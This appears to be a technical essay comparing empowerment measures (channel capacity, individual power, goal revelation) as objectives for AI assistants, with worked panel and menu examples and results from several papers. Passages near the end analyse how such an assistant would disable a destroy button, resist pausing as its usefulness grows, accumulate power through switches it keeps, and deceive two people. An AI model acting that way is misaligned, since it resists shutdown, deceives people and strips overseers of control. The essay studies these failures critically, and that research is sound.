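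Both patches share a deeper problem. The kitchen in the example can read only which meal is someone's favourite, so the face and the order agree by chance a quarter of the time, and burning dinner when they agree lowers the kitchen's score. If an AI could read people's values in full detail, unrelated sets of values would almost never match, so what it did when they matched would have practically no effect on its score under either patch. Yet the two sets match whenever people act on their own values. Harms makes a related point about the patch with three sets of values. If an AI's policy is chosen on the assumption that it can't tell what people want, and it turns out that it can, nobody knows what the policy will do.

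A reviewer of *0. CAST* suggested halving the subtracted term, among other repairs, but conceded that the AI might still accumulate resources and give them to the user. If this means halving the second term of Harms's formula, it doesn't fix even the dinner example, because the kitchen that burns dinner would score 0.60 and the honest one 0.55.

Harms discarded the formula, keeping it only as a warning. He learned from the failure to be extremely careful about subtracting anything that stands for people's values, and not to trust his own mathematics. None of the researchers who read the work had spotted the error, though he says few had examined the mathematics closely. The failure damages the wider proposal less than it might seem to, because Harms had never wanted anyone to train an AI on the formula. Even in 2024, he preferred training on carefully chosen examples of corrigible behaviour.

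### What survives

The comparison Ngo started with is the useful part. It holds the assistant's behaviour fixed, changes what the person values, lets them act on those values, and measures how well they do. It needs no subtraction. The kitchen that burns dinner scores 0, because the comparison includes the case where people's actions match their values. The comparison also doesn't reward an assistant for making random choices matter, since someone who presses at random gets 0.5 with either panel.

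Heitzig and Potham base their measure, individual power, on this kind of comparison. As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe it, each term in the measure gives the human a different hypothetical goal, while the robot follows the same policy whatever the goal.

Without the subtraction, though, the average does not distinguish a kitchen that follows orders from one that ignores orders and reads faces. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the robot has no access to the person's goal, so the goal can affect the world only through what the person does. But a real assistant can see a frown, so someone has to decide whether a frown counts as an action, like pressing a button, or as leaked information that the assistant should ignore. Harms would draw the line well short of thoughts. In a discussion of the series, he worried that he couldn't really control an AI that responded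 to the words going through his head, because it wouldn't give him space to think before he told it what to do.

Byrnes objects more basically to any measure of this sort. He argues that people's wants have causes, including hunger, upbringing and what other people say, but the ordinary idea of empowerment treats those wants as an uncaused starting point for what people do. The better an AI gets at modelling someone, the more it will treat their deepest desires as one more thing it can predict and influence. A commenter replied that wanting can be defined without assuming it is uncaused. In control theory, a system controls for something if it keeps pushing an error towards zero, and one can still ask how the system came to do that. That seems a sufficient answer as far as the calculation goes, since Ngo's average requires only a model of how people's actions would vary with their values.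 But it doesn't give the AI a reason to avoid influencing the causes of those values.

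## Can a measure count attainable goals and still allow for human error?

A measure can do both if its formula includes a model of how people actually behave. Heitzig and Potham's measure, individual power, starts from a list of goals a person might have. The model gives the chance that the person would reach each goal if they tried, and the formula combines these chances into a score in bits. This is close to what Ngo had in mind, but more detailed. Heitzig and Potham published an early version in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), and their August 2026 paper derives a revised version from axioms.

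The idea comes from the capability approach to welfare, developed by the economist Amartya Sen. Sen argued that how well off people are depends on what they are able to do and be, and not only on how satisfied they feel or how much they own. Someone who is fasting may eat as little as someone who is starving, but only the person fasting could choose to eat. Anyone applying the approach has to decide which capabilities matter, and Heitzig and Potham note that such a list is hard to compile. They instead count states of the world that a person might want, which a robot could take from its model of the world without understanding what those states mean to people.

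### The chance of reaching one goal

A goal here is a set of states, such as all the states in which the person is eating curry. Goal-attainment capability, C(*s*, *g*), is a number from 0 to 1 for how capable someone in state *s* is of reaching goal *g*:

- C(*s*, *g*) = 1 if *s* already satisfies *g*
- C(*s*, *g*) = 0 if *s* is a final state that doesn't satisfy *g*
- C(*s*, *g*) = γ × E[C(*s′*, *g*)] in every other case

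E averages over the possible next states *s′*. The average assumes that the person acts as the model predicts for someone with goal *g*, the assistant follows the same policy whatever the goal, and other people behave as they would on average across their own possible goals. The result is the probability that the person reaches the goal, with later success counting for less. Suppose someone who wants curry presses the right button nine times in ten, and γ is 0.99. Their capability for curry is 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891, or 0.882 if the curry takes one step longer to arrive.

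POWER, by contrast, assumes that the person acts perfectly. It also lets some outcomes be worth far more than others, whereas each goal in this measure counts for at most 1, so no single goal can dominate the total. The drawback is that goals are all or nothing. Someone who wants curry and gets something almost as good scores 0 for that goal, though they can still score on a broader goal, such as "curry or something like it", if the list includes one.

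Six axioms support this formula. One leads to the discount by requiring a goal that the person hasn't reached yet to score below 1, because people may stop caring about it while they wait. Under another, if two gambles share a possible result, the shared part can't affect which gamble scores higher. This is the central axiom of expected utility theory, and it means the formula must take an average. The axioms would still allow an average of, say, the square roots of the capabilities. Heitzig and Potham chose the plain average and a constant discount for simplicity, which they present as a pragmatic decision.

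### Adding up the goals

Individual power is the logarithm of a sum over the whole list of goals:

I(*s*) = log₂ Σ C(*s*, *g*)^ζ

The exponent ζ has to be above 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. If someone can reach any of *k* goals with certainty, their score is log₂ *k*, the same as their channel capacity.

In the two-panel example, suppose the goals are the four meals and γ is 1 for simplicity. With the meal panel connected, a person who presses for the meal they want has a capability of 1 for each meal, so the sum is 4 and the score is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. With the light panel connected, they can reach only the meal the kitchen had already chosen, so the sum is 1 and the score is 0 bits, however many lights there are. If they press at random on the meal panel, each capability is 1/4, the sum is 4 × 1/16 = 1/4, and the score is −2 bits.

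| Arrangement | Capabilities for the four meals | Individual power (bits) | Capacity (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meal panel, presses for the meal they want | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Meal panel, presses at random half the time | 0.625 each | 0.64 | 2 |
| Meal panel, always presses at random | 0.25 each | −2 | 2 |
| Meal panel, always presses for soup | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Light panel, kitchen serves soup | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 10 |

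These results depend on the list of goals leaving out the light patterns.

The scores can be negative because none of the four goals is true before dinner. Heitzig and Potham normally require the goals to cover every state, so the person has always attained at least one and never scores below 0. Adding the goal "dinner hasn't arrived yet" would raise the three main scores to 2.32, 1 and 0.32 bits, in the same order as before. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues drop the requirement because they don't want to give credit for a goal that is met before anybody acts. Without the requirement, individual power falls to minus infinity when no goal is attainable, which would happen if someone rewired the panel so that each button brought the wrong meal.

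The form of the sum also comes from axioms:

| What the axiom demands | What it forces |
|---|---|
| Renaming the goals changes nothing, and a goal that is equally attainable in two situations doesn't affect which scores higher | A sum that applies the same rule to every goal |
| Adding a goal the person can't reach changes nothing | An unreachable goal contributes zero |
| Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises power | A rule that curves upwards |
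| Shrinking every capability by the same factor leaves rankings as they were | A power of C, which has to be above 1 because of the upward curve |
| Power over two unrelated matters adds up | A logarithm |

The last of these is easy to check. If someone can choose among 4 meals and, separately, among 8 films, they can bring about 32 combinations. That is 5 bits, the sum of 2 bits for the meal and 3 for the film.

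The third axiom, which Heitzig and Potham call reliability preference, is the most debatable. They argue that a choice between two certain outcomes gives someone more power than a choice between two coin tosses. With an exponent of 2, the two certain outcomes score 1 bit, while the coin tosses, which have four possible outcomes, each attainable with probability 1/2, score 0. That seems reasonable, but the axiom also rewards an assistant for neglecting goals a person is already bad at achieving. Suppose someone's capability is 0.9 for getting soup and 0.5 for getting curry, so the squares add up to 1.06. Raising soup to 1 and cutting curry to 0.4 brings the sum to 1.16, so the assistant would make that trade.

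The argument for setting the exponent ζ to exactly 2 rests mostly on elegance. Someone who can bring about any of *k* outcomes scores log₂ *k*. If all *k* are equally likely whatever the person does, the score is (1 − ζ) log₂ *k*. One could say that the person is all-powerful in the first case and nature is in the second, so the two scores should be equally far from zero. This requires ζ to be 2. But the argument relies on negative scores, which the coverage requirement rules out.

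### What human error changes

Channel capacity falls when the kitchen is unreliable but not when the person is, whereas individual power treats both kinds of unreliability alike. A careful person scores 0.64 bits if the kitchen ignores half the orders and serves a random meal instead, and so does someone with a perfect kitchen who presses at random half the time. The assistant therefore has as much reason to label the buttons as to repair the kitchen. For someone who had been pressing at random because the buttons had no labels, adding them would raise individual power by up to 4 bits.

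However, the exponent can also lead the assistant to take away the person's choice of meal. Suppose a person presses the button for the meal they want only 40% of the time, and each of the other three 20% of the time. The meal panel then scores log₂(4 × 0.16), or −0.64 bits, and the light panel scores 0. If the assistant can't improve the labels, it connects the light panel, and the kitchen serves a fixed meal that the person wants only a quarter of the time. With four meals and an exponent of 2, this happens to anyone who presses the right button less than half the time. An exponent of 1 would avoid this, but the reliability axiom rules it out.

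Error also limits how many options the assistant should offer. Take a Boltzmann-rational person, for whom the option they want is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, and give them *k* options that each satisfy a different goal. Their chance of picking the right one is

C = e^β / (e^β + *k* − 1)

so individual power is

I = log₂ *k* + ζ log₂ e^β − ζ log₂(e^β + *k* − 1)

The first term grows with the number of options, and the last term subtracts more as mistakes become likelier. The two effects balance when 1/*k* = ζ/(e^β + *k* − 1), which gives the best menu size:

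*k* = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1)

If β is 3 and ζ is 2, the best menu has about 19 options.

| Options | Chance of picking the right one | Individual power (bits) | Capacity (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 87% | 1.60 | 2 |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 | 4.25 |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 | 6.64 |
| 1,024 | 2% | −1.40 | 10 |

An assistant that maximises capacity always prefers the longer menu. One that maximises individual power stops adding options at some point, but when β = 3 it stops at 19, where the person gets the wrong thing almost half the time. That is a high error rate for an ideal menu. The rate is similar for other values of β, because the chance of choosing correctly at the best size is roughly 1 − 1/ζ, so an exponent of 2 always gives about one half or a little more. With an exponent of 4 and β = 3, the best menu would have 6 options and the person would choose correctly 80% of the time.

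The model also penalizes long menus, because it treats every extra option as one more equally tempting mistake. People can find a word among the tens of thousands in a dictionary because the words are in alphabetical order. An assistant could make a long menu easier to use by arranging it well, which would amount to raising β. Heitzig and Potham let β vary between situations, so the assistant gains by creating situations in which people think clearly.

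### Asking "are you sure?"

The assistant can use the same reasoning to decide when to check an order. In Heitzig and Potham's example, a person wants the assistant to do either task A or task B, and makes a mistake 10% of the time when giving or confirming an order. The assistant commits in advance to acting only after the person gives the same answer *k* times in a row. If the answers disagree, the process starts again. Each answer takes one step, and the person's discount factor is 0.99.

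If the assistant obeys at once, the person's capability for the task they want is 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891. Asking for one confirmation raises it to 0.964, because a wrong order goes through only if the person makes the same mistake twice. A second confirmation lowers it to 0.958, because the extra delay and more frequent restarts reduce capability more than catching the remaining errors increases it. The assistant therefore asks once. An assistant that maximises capacity has no reason to ask, because capacity doesn't account for the person's mistakes.

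In the 2025 version of the example, the assistant asked twice because the calculation didn't discount the time that the first round takes. The exact number of confirmations means little, since it depends on this small modelling choice, but the general result is sensible. The assistant should check orders when mistakes are common and waiting does little harm.

In both versions, the assistant cares only about the person's current power. Heitzig and Potham say that an assistant that also cares about later power would ask more often, because the person keeps the choice until the task is done. This is a mild form of the problem with the dinner voucher. With a discount of only 1% per step, the assistant can stall for some time, but not forever, because a person who never gets the task done has a capability of 0 for it.

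### The control panel of the universe

The most extreme case of human error is the "control panel of the universe" from the discussion of Ngo's proposal, which its owner isn't clever enough to operate. Suppose the panel has a million buttons, and each brings about a different future that the person might want. Its capacity is 19.9 bits. If the person can do no better than press at random, their capability for each future is one in a million, and with an exponent of 2 their individual power is −19.9 bits. The assistant could raise this to 0 bits by choosing one of the futures itself, or to 2 bits by replacing the panel with four buttons that the person understands.

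Individual power therefore accounts for the limits of a person's intelligence, as Ngo had wanted, and also gives the assistant a reason to make the panel usable. In an example from the 2025 paper, a person has two buttons and wants one of two tasks done. If they don't know which button does what, they succeed half the time and score −1 bit, less than the 0 bits they would score if the assistant just did one of the tasks. If the assistant commits to what each button will do and tells them, a reliable person scores 1 bit. An assistant with only a few buttons to offer would assign each a different plan, choosing the plans that together best serve the person's possible goals.

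All this depends on how accurately the assistant models the person. It will give people a panel they can't work if it overestimates them, or take away choices they could have handled if it underestimates them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say that their own theorems apply to the real person only as far as the model is accurate. Heitzig and Potham worry that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models, and hence "wishful thinking", especially about human behaviour. The worry is serious because an assistant can get a high score much more easily by believing that people are competent than by helping them become so. The model would have to come from a process that isn't rewarded for raising the score.

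The 2025 version modelled people as expecting the worst action that the assistant hadn't ruled out. Heitzig and Potham explained that they chose this inaccurate assumption to reward the assistant for making commitments. The 2026 version takes the model of human behaviour as given.

### A key and a door

The only experiment so far is small. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham built a grid world in which a locked door separates a simulated person from the square they want to reach. The person can't open the door, but a robot can fetch the key. The robot doesn't know which square the person wants, and its list of goals contains every open square.

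Training had two phases. In the first, the program learned how the simulated person would move towards each possible goal. In the second, the robot learned to increase the person's long-term power, with an exponent of 2. In all five training runs, which differed only in their random seeds, the robot picked up the key, unlocked the door and then moved out of the way so the person could get through, though it received no separate reward for any of these steps.

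This shows that a learning program can optimise the measure, at least in a world small enough to store a value for every situation in a table. It provides little evidence that individual power is better than its rivals. Opening the door also raises the person's channel capacity, because it brings more squares within reach. The assistant that Du and colleagues built had already learned to clear blocks out of a person's way. The experiment had no other assistant for comparison and no trivial options like the lights, and the person was a program whose behaviour the robot had learned in advance. Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to make the approach fail, and for tests with real people in large environments.

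### What the assistant would do that people might not like

An assistant usually affects more than one person, so Heitzig and Potham combine individual scores in a way that gives most weight to whoever has the least power. At the setting they recommended in 2025, if the assistant takes away someone's last choice between two options, no gain to one other person who already has such a choice can make up for it. They combine scores over time and over uncertain futures in a similar way, so the assistant prefers people's power to be steady and predictable. It also favours better-scoring actions without always taking the best one, in case the measure has missed something important.

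Heitzig and Potham then work out what such an assistant would do about its own off-switches. Suppose one button pauses the assistant, another destroys it, and the assistant can disable either. A working button gives the person another option, which adds to their power. But the person can achieve less while the assistant is paused, and permanently less if they destroy it. For most settings, the assistant disables the destroy button. It leaves the pause button working unless it expects the person to use the buttons too often, or its own help is worth too much to them.

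In the 2025 calculation, the person can attain the equivalent of 100 goals with the assistant running. If the person has a 1% chance of pressing the destroy button at each step, the assistant never enables the button. If the chance is 0.1%, the assistant enables the button only if the person could still attain about 92 of the 100 goals without its help.

The 2026 paper has an example in which the person scores 100 with the assistant and 90 without it. The assistant keeps the pause button working as long as the chance of a pause at each step is below about 1 in 11. That figure treats the scores as numbers of goals, although the proposition it illustrates states them in bits, and ten bits is a factor of about a thousand. In bits, with the assistant's help worth *d* bits, a chance *p* of a pause at each step and the inequality parameters at 1, the paper's formula for long-term power keeps the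 pause button working only if

γ*p*(2^*d* − 1) < 1

where γ is now the assistant's discount factor. At 0.99, the limit is about 1 in 7 if the help is worth 3 bits, and about 1 in 1,000 if it is worth 10. The more useful the assistant becomes, the less willing it is to let anybody pause it.

Heitzig and Potham reply that the assistant does these things only when they increase human power, so it isn't clear that they are undesirable. This is not very reassuring, because people are most likely to want a destroy button when the assistant's model or measure is wrong, and the assistant uses that same model and measure to decide whether to disable the button. One adjustment they propose might help, which is to make the assistant assume a small probability that it will break down or even start minimising human power. They intend this mainly to stop people from becoming too dependent on the assistant,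 but it would also give the assistant a reason to keep the button working.

The assistant may also gain power without meaning to. In another of the 2025 examples, a robot opens a series of boxes full of switches, each of which controls some part of the world. Fewer than half the switches have labels that a person can read. The robot gives those to the person and keeps the rest, because handing over switches the person can't use would only delay opening the next box. The person's power grows with every box, but the robot's grows faster, and individual power includes no penalty for this.

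Finally, the assistant may mislead people about each other. Suppose two people must each decide whether to insist or give way. If both insist, each reaches their goal with probability 1/6. If only one insists, that person is certain to succeed and the other has a 1/3 chance. If both give way, each has a 3/4 chance. Each does best by giving way if the other insists and insisting if the other gives way, so if they predict each other correctly, one insists and the other gives way. If the assistant convinces each of them that the other will insist, both give way. With an exponent of 2, this raises their combined score from −3.3 to −1.8 bits, so the assistant deceives them both.

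The lie raises the average chance of success from 2/3 to 3/4 and helps the worse-off person most, so one could defend it in this case. But it works only as long as people believe the assistant, and the example ends before they can find out that it lied. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for any gap between what people expect of each other and what the assistant itself predicts. That would make honesty a separate objective, because in a case like this one lying increases the measure of power.

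## How do the measures bound one another, and how often do they disagree?

The light panel has a capacity of 10 bits, but gives someone who cares only about dinner an individual power of 0. Under some conditions, a high capacity does guarantee that a person can achieve a lot, which would be convenient because an assistant can calculate capacity without a list of goals. But the known guarantees all assume that a person might care about any state of the world, so none of them covers someone who cares only about dinner.

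### Results that favour capacity

Heitzig and Potham prove that individual power is at least as large as capacity if every outcome is a goal, the exponent ζ is 1, and the person always takes the action most likely to bring about the outcome they want. The proof covers a single choice, like one press of a button.

With an exponent of 1, individual power is log₂ *Z*, where *Z* adds up the best available chance of each outcome:

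*Z* = Σ over *s′* of [max over *a* of P(*s′* | *a*)]

Dividing each of those best chances by *Z* gives a probability distribution over outcomes. No action makes any outcome more than *Z* times as likely as it is under that distribution, so capacity is at most log₂ *Z* bits, which is the individual power. The two measures are equal if every button reliably brings a different outcome. If the kitchen ignores half the orders and serves a random meal instead, *Z* is 4 × 0.625 = 2.5, so individual power is 1.32 bits, while capacity is 0.45 bits.

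The guarantee is weaker when the exponent is above 1. Individual power is then at least

max over p(*a*) of [I(*A*; *S′*) − (ζ − 1) H(*S′* | *A*)]

which is capacity with an extra deduction for noise. For example, if the kitchen always picks dinner at random, capacity is 0 bits. With an exponent of 2, individual power is −2 bits, exactly the minimum that this formula allows.

The guarantee can fail when people make errors. Someone who presses at random half the time has an individual power of 1.32 bits on a meal panel whose capacity is 2 bits, even with an exponent of 1. The guarantee also requires every outcome to be a goal, which is even more restrictive because each pattern of lights must then count as much as a meal. Heitzig and Potham conjecture that similar inequalities hold for sequences of decisions.

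*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* links information to reward instead. Its bound, √(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × average reward, rests on these assumptions:

- The person is Boltzmann-rational with reliability β, taking into account how the assistant behaves.
- Each possible reward function divides a fixed total among all the states (apart from a constant shift), and every division is equally likely.
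- For some pair of human and assistant policies, the person has a positive chance of reaching every state.
- The discount factor is close enough to 1.

The average covers both the possible reward functions and the possible starting states, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The proof depends on looking so far ahead that the present action no longer directly affects the state of the world. The action still carries information about that state, because it reveals something about what the person wants, which will keep shaping what they do. Someone who orders soup today will probably order soup next year, but not because of today's order. A Boltzmann-rational person chooses almost at random when the choice makes little difference to their reward, so actions that reveal a lot about what they want imply that they have a fair amount of reward to gain.

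Suppose effective empowerment is 0.72 bits, or 0.5 in the natural units that the proof uses. The average reward is then guaranteed to be at least 0.38 if β is 5, but only 0.04 if β is 50, so for a given amount of information the guarantee is weaker for people who choose more reliably. The guarantee also doesn't limit regret (the gap between what someone gets and the best they could have got), so a person could receive the guaranteed reward and still do far worse than they would with a better assistant.

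The most recent result, from Ji, Levine and colleagues' *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026), concerns an agent that will learn its reward function only later. If the world has a finite number of states and the distribution of rewards is isotropic, meaning that it favours no direction over any other, then the capacity of the agent's present state sets a minimum on how well it can adapt. This partly confirms the old hypothesis that keeping options open helps with many different goals.

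Ji and colleagues also prove that the guarantee can fail completely if the distribution isn't isotropic, so that a state with high capacity may allow no adaptation. This happens on the light panel when rewards depend only on dinner, because learning which meal you like best doesn't help if you can control only the lights.

The guarantee can also fail when states vary continuously. A perfectly precise dial that sets the temperature of soup anywhere between 70.0 and 70.1 degrees has unlimited capacity, but nobody would enjoy the soup much more at one setting than at another. Ji and colleagues prove that capacity can be unbounded while the benefit of adapting to a continuous reward is arbitrarily small.

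### What information does for regret

*The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) contains a theorem about regret, but it doesn't help an assistant decide which panel to connect. The paper studies agents that practise before they have any task. Each agent learns a set of skills, which are policies, and tries to make the states it visits carry as much information as possible about which skill it is using. This is a capacity calculation with whole policies as the inputs.

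After practising, the agent starts from some pattern of behaviour, and an adversary picks the reward function that is worst for it. The agent can change its behaviour, but pays a cost that grows with the size of the change, measured in information. For the best possible starting pattern, the theorem gives

worst case of (regret + cost of changing) = max I(skill; state)

The best starting pattern is the average behaviour of the learned skills.

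On the meal panel, the skills are the four buttons, the maximum information is 2 bits, and the best starting pattern presses all four equally often. If the adversary makes soup valuable enough, the agent should switch to pressing only the soup button, which carries a penalty of 2 bits. On the light panel, the penalty is 10 bits. A higher capacity therefore makes the worst case worse. The theorem shows how to prepare for an unknown task in a given world, but it gives an assistant no reason to prefer a world with a higher capacity.

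The theorem also assumes that the agent can make the best change in a single exact step, without having to explore. Eysenbach and colleagues call this model of learning somewhat unrealistic.

The learned skills cover few of the possible tasks. Each skill is optimal for some reward function, but except in special cases, the agent learns no more distinct skills than there are states. The number of policies that might be optimal can be as high as the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. With 4 actions and 10 states, the agent learns at most 10 of up to about a million such policies. Someone whose goal requires one of the others would have to use a worse skill or wait for the agent to learn a new one.

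### From individual power to capacity in three steps

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect the measures without assuming that every outcome matters. They use goal revelation, which is how many bits an observer of events learns about which goal the person was pursuing:

goal revelation = I(*G*; *ξ*) = H(*G*) − H(*G* | *ξ*)

Here *G* is the person's goal and *ξ* (the Greek letter xi) is the whole sequence of states. For a single press, this is the part of realised information that the goal explains. Their main theorem is

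floor from individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ realised information ≤ capacity

The inequality on the right holds, as before, because capacity is a maximum over patterns of behaviour that include the person's own.

The middle inequality holds because the goal can affect the world only through the person's actions. The robot doesn't know the goal, and the kitchen doesn't respond to it directly, so events can't reveal more about the goal than the actions put into them. When there are several steps, the calculation has to separate the person's influence on the world from their reactions to it. Someone who always smiles when the sun comes out hasn't influenced the weather, though their smiles carry information about it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore use directed information, which counts only what the actions so far add to a prediction of the next state. The inequality then follows from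 a theorem that James Massey proved in 1990 for communication channels with feedback.

The left-hand inequality comes from a guessing game. An observer sees what happened and guesses that the person wanted whichever goal came about. If people usually get what they want, the guess is usually right, and an observer who usually guesses right must have learned something about the goal. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, makes this exact. With *N* equally likely goals, an observer who is wrong with probability *e* has at most

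h(*e*) + *e* log₂(*N* − 1)

bits of uncertainty left, where h(*e*) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability *e*. The observer is right at least as often as the average capability, which is at least 2^I / *N*, where I is individual power. So the floor is

B = log₂ *N* − h(*e*) − *e* log₂(*N* − 1), with *e* = 1 − 2^I / *N*

and it is 0 when individual power is 0 or less.

With the four meals as the goals, the panels give these figures in bits:

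| Arrangement | Floor (ζ = 2) | Floor (ζ = 1) | Goal revelation | Realised information | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meal panel, presses for the meal they want | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Meal panel, presses at random half the time | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 2 | 2 |
| Meal panel, always presses at random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Light panel, always presses at random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Someone who presses at random half the time still gets the meal they want five times out of eight, but the exponent of 2 that Heitzig and Potham recommend reduces the lower bound almost to zero.

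Individual power can be higher than capacity, as it is with the unreliable kitchen, so it isn't itself the floor. But the floor rises whenever individual power rises above 0, so an assistant that maximises individual power also maximises the amount of revelation it can guarantee, though not necessarily revelation itself.

The uncertainty that Ellis and colleagues used to train their writing assistant has no fixed place in this chain, because it can be far above capacity. If someone presses one of 1,024 disconnected buttons at random, their choice has 10 bits of uncertainty, but the capacity is zero because the buttons have no effect.

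### What the chain assumes

The whole chain of bounds assumes that the person keeps one goal throughout the measured period, and that the person, the robot and the observer can all see the full state of the world. The observer also needs a prior probability for each goal. This prior describes the observer's uncertainty about the goal, so being predictable doesn't lower the score of someone who has always wanted soup, although it did when realised information was calculated from the person's habits alone.

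The lower bound requires that all the goals be equally likely in advance and that no sequence of events satisfy two of them, so "soup" and "something hot" can't both be goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues avoid this second restriction by counting only the first goal that comes about. This weakens the guarantee, because if the kitchen and the garden are both goals, a person who wants to reach the garden counts as failing if they pass through the kitchen on the way. The bound also requires that no goal be satisfied at the start, since the observer could then guess it before anyone had acted.

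### Reliably getting the wrong thing

A person can reveal their goal perfectly and never achieve it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show this with two goals and an interface that brings about the one the person wants 90% of the time and fails the same way for both goals the other 10%. An observer identifies the goal whenever the interface works and learns nothing when it fails, so revelation is 0.9 bits.

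If the connections are swapped, so that pursuing either goal brings about the other, the observer can still work out what the person was trying to do, and revelation stays at 0.9 bits. The person's success rate falls from 90% to 0, and the floor (with an exponent of 1) falls from 0.531 bits to 0.

Mutual information depends on whether different goals lead to different outcomes, not on which goal leads to which outcome. If someone rewires the meal panel so that each button brings the next button's meal, people who keep pressing the button for the meal they want never get that meal, but they still reveal 2 bits, the maximum. Realised information and capacity also remain at 2 bits. So no calculation based only on these three numbers can guarantee that a person ever succeeds.

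The example assumes that people keep pressing the same buttons after the swap. Someone who noticed the pattern could press the button before the one they wanted and get the right meal every time. The problem is therefore worst when an interface keeps changing or when people act too rarely to learn how it works.

Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022), in *First Contact*, ran into the same problem while designing interfaces that turn signals such as eye movements into commands. If someone shuffles the keys on a keyboard, each key still types exactly one character, so a keypress carries the same information about the next state of the screen, but most people would find the keyboard much harder to use.

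Their solution was to add the information that flows from the present state to the person's command. They assumed that a confusing interface makes people's commands more random, which lowers this extra term. Writing *x* for the command, the total is

I(*s*; *x*) + I(*x*; *s′* | *s*) = I(*x*; (*s*, *s′*))

They tested this score on about 540,000 time steps of recordings from earlier studies, in which people typed with their eyes, controlled a simulated robot arm or played Lunar Lander. It predicted how well people did in four of the five tasks. The average rank correlation was 0.43, where 1 means two scores put everything in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

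In one set of Lunar Lander recordings, the correlation was at first strongly negative. The assistant prevented crashes by ignoring many of the player's commands, which reduced the player's influence over the next moment but increased it over the rest of the game. When Reddy and colleagues measured influence over the end of the game, the correlation became positive. They acknowledge that choosing the right delay requires knowing how far ahead the user wants to have an effect.

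They also asked 12 people to move a cursor with a mouse whose direction the computer had rotated by a random angle. The computer tried different angles and tracked the information score. In under 30 minutes, it found settings that let people reach the target much faster than random ones. It usually settled on either a normal mouse or one that moved the cursor in exactly the opposite direction.

People can learn to use a reversed mouse fairly easily, but the example shows how much the method depends on human confusion. An interface that did the wrong thing in a simple, consistent way could score almost as well as one that did the right thing. Individual power separates the two directly because it measures whether people reach the goal they are pursuing. However, it requires a list of goals and a model of what people would do when pursuing each one, neither of which Reddy and colleagues needed.

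### A simulation with 50,000 states

Examples like the swapped interface show that the measures can disagree, but not how often. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore generated 1,000 random environments, each with 50 states. In every state, a simulated person chose one of eight actions, which led to one of five outcomes. For each action, they drew the outcome probabilities uniformly at random from all possible distributions. Each outcome was a goal, and the person always took the action most likely to achieve their current goal. They calculated individual power with an exponent of 1 and no discount.

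The inequalities held in all 50,000 states. Capacity averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274. Individual power averaged 1.228 bits, about twice the capacity, which fits Heitzig and Potham's result for people who make no mistakes. Realised information equalled goal revelation, because a person who never acts at random has no goal-blind influence.

Five equally likely goals carry 2.32 bits of uncertainty, and an observer learned only about a fifth of that. Most of the rest, 1.687 bits, was lost because the actions had unreliable results. Another 0.138 bits was lost because two goals called for the same action in about a third of the states.

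Kendall's τ, a rank correlation based on pairs of states, averaged 0.751 between capacity and revelation, 0.619 between revelation and the floor, and 0.581 between capacity and the floor. A τ of 0.751 means that two measures put a pair of states in the same order roughly 88% of the time, and 0.581 means about 79%. The floor ranks these states in the same order as individual power, so 0.581 is also the average τ between capacity and individual power.

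The state with the highest capacity also had the highest revelation in 57.8% of the environments, and the state with the highest revelation also had the highest floor in 41.8%. With 50 states in each environment, two unrelated scores would share a top state only 2% of the time, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues understate the agreement when they compare it to a coin flip. The disagreements were usually small. On average, the state with the highest floor had more revelation than about 96% of the states in its environment, and it was in the top tenth for revelation in 88.2% of environments.

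The measures agreed less as the number of outcomes and actions increased. The correlation between capacity and revelation fell from 0.863 with three outcomes and four actions to 0.700 with eight outcomes and twelve actions. Over the same range, the correlation between revelation and the floor fell from 0.693 to 0.556. Real situations involve far more than eight outcomes, but nobody has shown that the trend continues.

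Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that the set-up also favours agreement between the measures. Every outcome was a goal, so no trivial choices, like the lights or the board of switches, could raise capacity without helping anyone. No interface was scrambled, so revealing a goal generally went with achieving it. The simulated person was perfectly rational, which removed another source of disagreement, since random actions can raise realised information without revealing a goal. The simulation is therefore more useful as evidence that the measures differ even in favourable conditions than as an estimate of how often they would differ in practice.

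### Measuring revelation from records

The lower bound from individual power requires a model of what people would do if they had other goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive another lower bound that uses only records of what people actually did, which a company that runs an AI system has. This second bound also allows goals to overlap.

The calculation needs two averages. The success rate *P* is how often people achieve the goal they are pursuing. The other, *K*, is the average number of goals on the list that a session satisfies, whether or not anyone wanted them. With *N* goals on the list, *K*/*N* is how often a session would satisfy a goal picked at random. The theorem is

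goal revelation ≥ *P* log₂(*P* / (*K*/*N*)) + (1 − *P*) log₂((1 − *P*) / (1 − *K*/*N*))

The right-hand side, called the satisfaction floor, measures how far the success rate is from chance. It is 0 when people do exactly as well as chance. For someone who presses at random half the time on the meal panel, *P* is 0.625 and *K*/*N* is 0.25, so the floor is 0.45 bits, which equals the goal revelation in the table.

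Suppose a meal service has eight possible goals, including overlapping ones like "soup" and "something hot", and each dinner satisfies two of them on average, so customers would achieve their goal 25% of the time by chance. If they achieve it 80% of the time, they reveal at least 0.96 bits. If the success rate drops to 50% after the service hands more decisions to an AI system, this minimum falls to 0.21 bits. A steady fall in the minimum could warn people that they are losing control in steps too small to notice individually.

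The numbers can be no more accurate than the records they come from. A program can check which goals each session satisfied if the goals are precise enough, but someone also has to find out which goal the person was pursuing. The theorem assumes that all the goals are equally common. In real records they won't be, so an analyst would have to average within each goal first and then across goals. The result also depends on which goals are on the list and how the records are divided into sessions.

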